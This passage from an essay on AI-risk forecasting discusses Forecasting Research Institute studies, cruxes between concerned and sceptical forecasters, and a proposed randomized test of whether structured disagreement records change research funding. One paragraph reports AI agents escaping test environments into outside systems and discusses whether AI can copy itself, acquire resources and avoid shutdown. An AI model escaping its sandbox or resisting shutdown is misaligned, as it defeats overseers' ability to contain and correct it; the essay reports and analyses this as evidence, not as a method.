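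Forecasting is a more interesting case because most of the sceptics were superforecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that, on FRI's own test, AI agents are now statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters. Its author works with a company that builds such agents, and warns that recent tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict contests. If the question resolves as yes, the median sceptic's estimate should double, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

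Other cruxes are harder to judge. In 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had escaped test environments and got into outside systems, and it paused some training. This is relevant to the project's best shared crux, whether evaluators would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the question requires an evaluator to conclude that leading models can do all three outside a test, and a break-in doesn't establish that. Pausing a training run is also different from trying to destroy a model. Rosenberg and colleagues had foreseen a problem of this kind. A participant who expects dangerous AI may imagine an alarming version of a "yes", while a sceptic may imagine one that meets the criteria only on a technicality. Both could then find that the same incident fitted their expectations.

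In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government also came close to meeting this condition when it suspended foreigners' access to two models. The suspension didn't count because the company had already released them.

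The concerned group's best crux was whether three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Soares, one of the five, was still arguing in March 2026 that advanced AI could kill everyone, so three of the other four would probably have to halve theirs for the answer to be yes.

We still know little about whether forecasters have updated as they said they would. In 2023, some concerned participants lowered their estimates substantially because politicians were paying attention to AI. Yet the median concerned participant had expected a whole set of AI policies to make less than three points of difference. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this inconsistent.

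FRI could learn more without waiting for 2030 by asking the same 22 people again about the mathematics and forecasting questions. AI forecasters could provide such estimates more cheaply, but they can't yet replace people here. Every crux depends on conditional questions, and according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, FRI found about a year earlier that AI systems were significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions.

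The expert panel may provide a better test. Its median expert gave a 2% chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. If progress stays ahead of the panel's forecasts, the experts' overall estimates should move towards 10%, and FRI can ask them whether they have.

### Whether clearer disagreement is enough

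A critic could fairly say that these records rarely settle anything. Months of structured argument barely changed either camp's views, three years of results didn't show whose view of extinction was better, and researchers who dropped an agenda mostly credited something other than the records. On this view, the effort would be better spent on experiments, which changed what Barnes, Christiano and the DeepMind team worked on.

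The usual reply is that people who continue to disagree can still benefit from knowing exactly where they disagree. Policymakers who know what experts and accurate forecasters believe can say which assumptions they themselves reject. People can also stop arguing about questions that aren't cruxes for either side, such as US economic growth. Funders can act without a consensus. If half of a funder's advisers think an agenda will fail because its method won't scale, the funder can pay for a test of that.

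This reply is right about what records could do, but it relies mostly on imagined uses. Apart from the MIRI grant, it is hard to name a decision about a research agenda that would have gone differently without a record. The experiments the critic prefers are also less of an alternative to records than they seem, because somebody has to work out which experiment would matter to both sides. The dispute between the critic and the defender is empirical, but nobody has run the obvious test.

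### A controlled test

The organisers would choose one agenda and a few claims that an experiment will settle within a year, such as whether an ambitious interpretability method can find a planted goal missed by a method that needs fewer resources. They would randomly assign researchers and grant-makers to three groups. Everyone would read the agenda's own account of its theory of impact. The second group would also read an ordinary critical essay, and the third would also read a structured record of the same length, containing the same objections along with the people who hold them, their cruxes and the replies. The organisers would need the second group to tell whether the structure had helped or whether any criticism would have had the same effect.

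Participants would give probabilities for the claims and divide a fixed budget between the agenda and its alternatives. They would do this before reading, immediately afterwards and six months later. Someone with no stake in the agenda or the record would collect the answers. After the experiment, the organisers could score everyone's forecasts.

Finding enough people would be difficult. If 35% of one group and 51% of another reported a lasting change, the organisers would need about 150 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 specialists and got only 53 responses. It would be more practical to have each person judge several agendas, with a structured record for a random half and an essay for the rest, so that people served as their own comparison.

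A funder could run a version with real money. Its staff would write down a provisional grant for every application, then receive a structured record for a randomly chosen half and spend equal extra time on the others. If they revised grants in both halves equally often and by similar amounts, the records probably had little effect on the decisions. If they revised grants in the first half more, the funder would still need to check whether the changes were improvements, because a slanted record can change a grant as easily as a fair one. Staff could forecast each project's results before and after revising its grant, and the funder could later check which forecasts were closer to the actual results.
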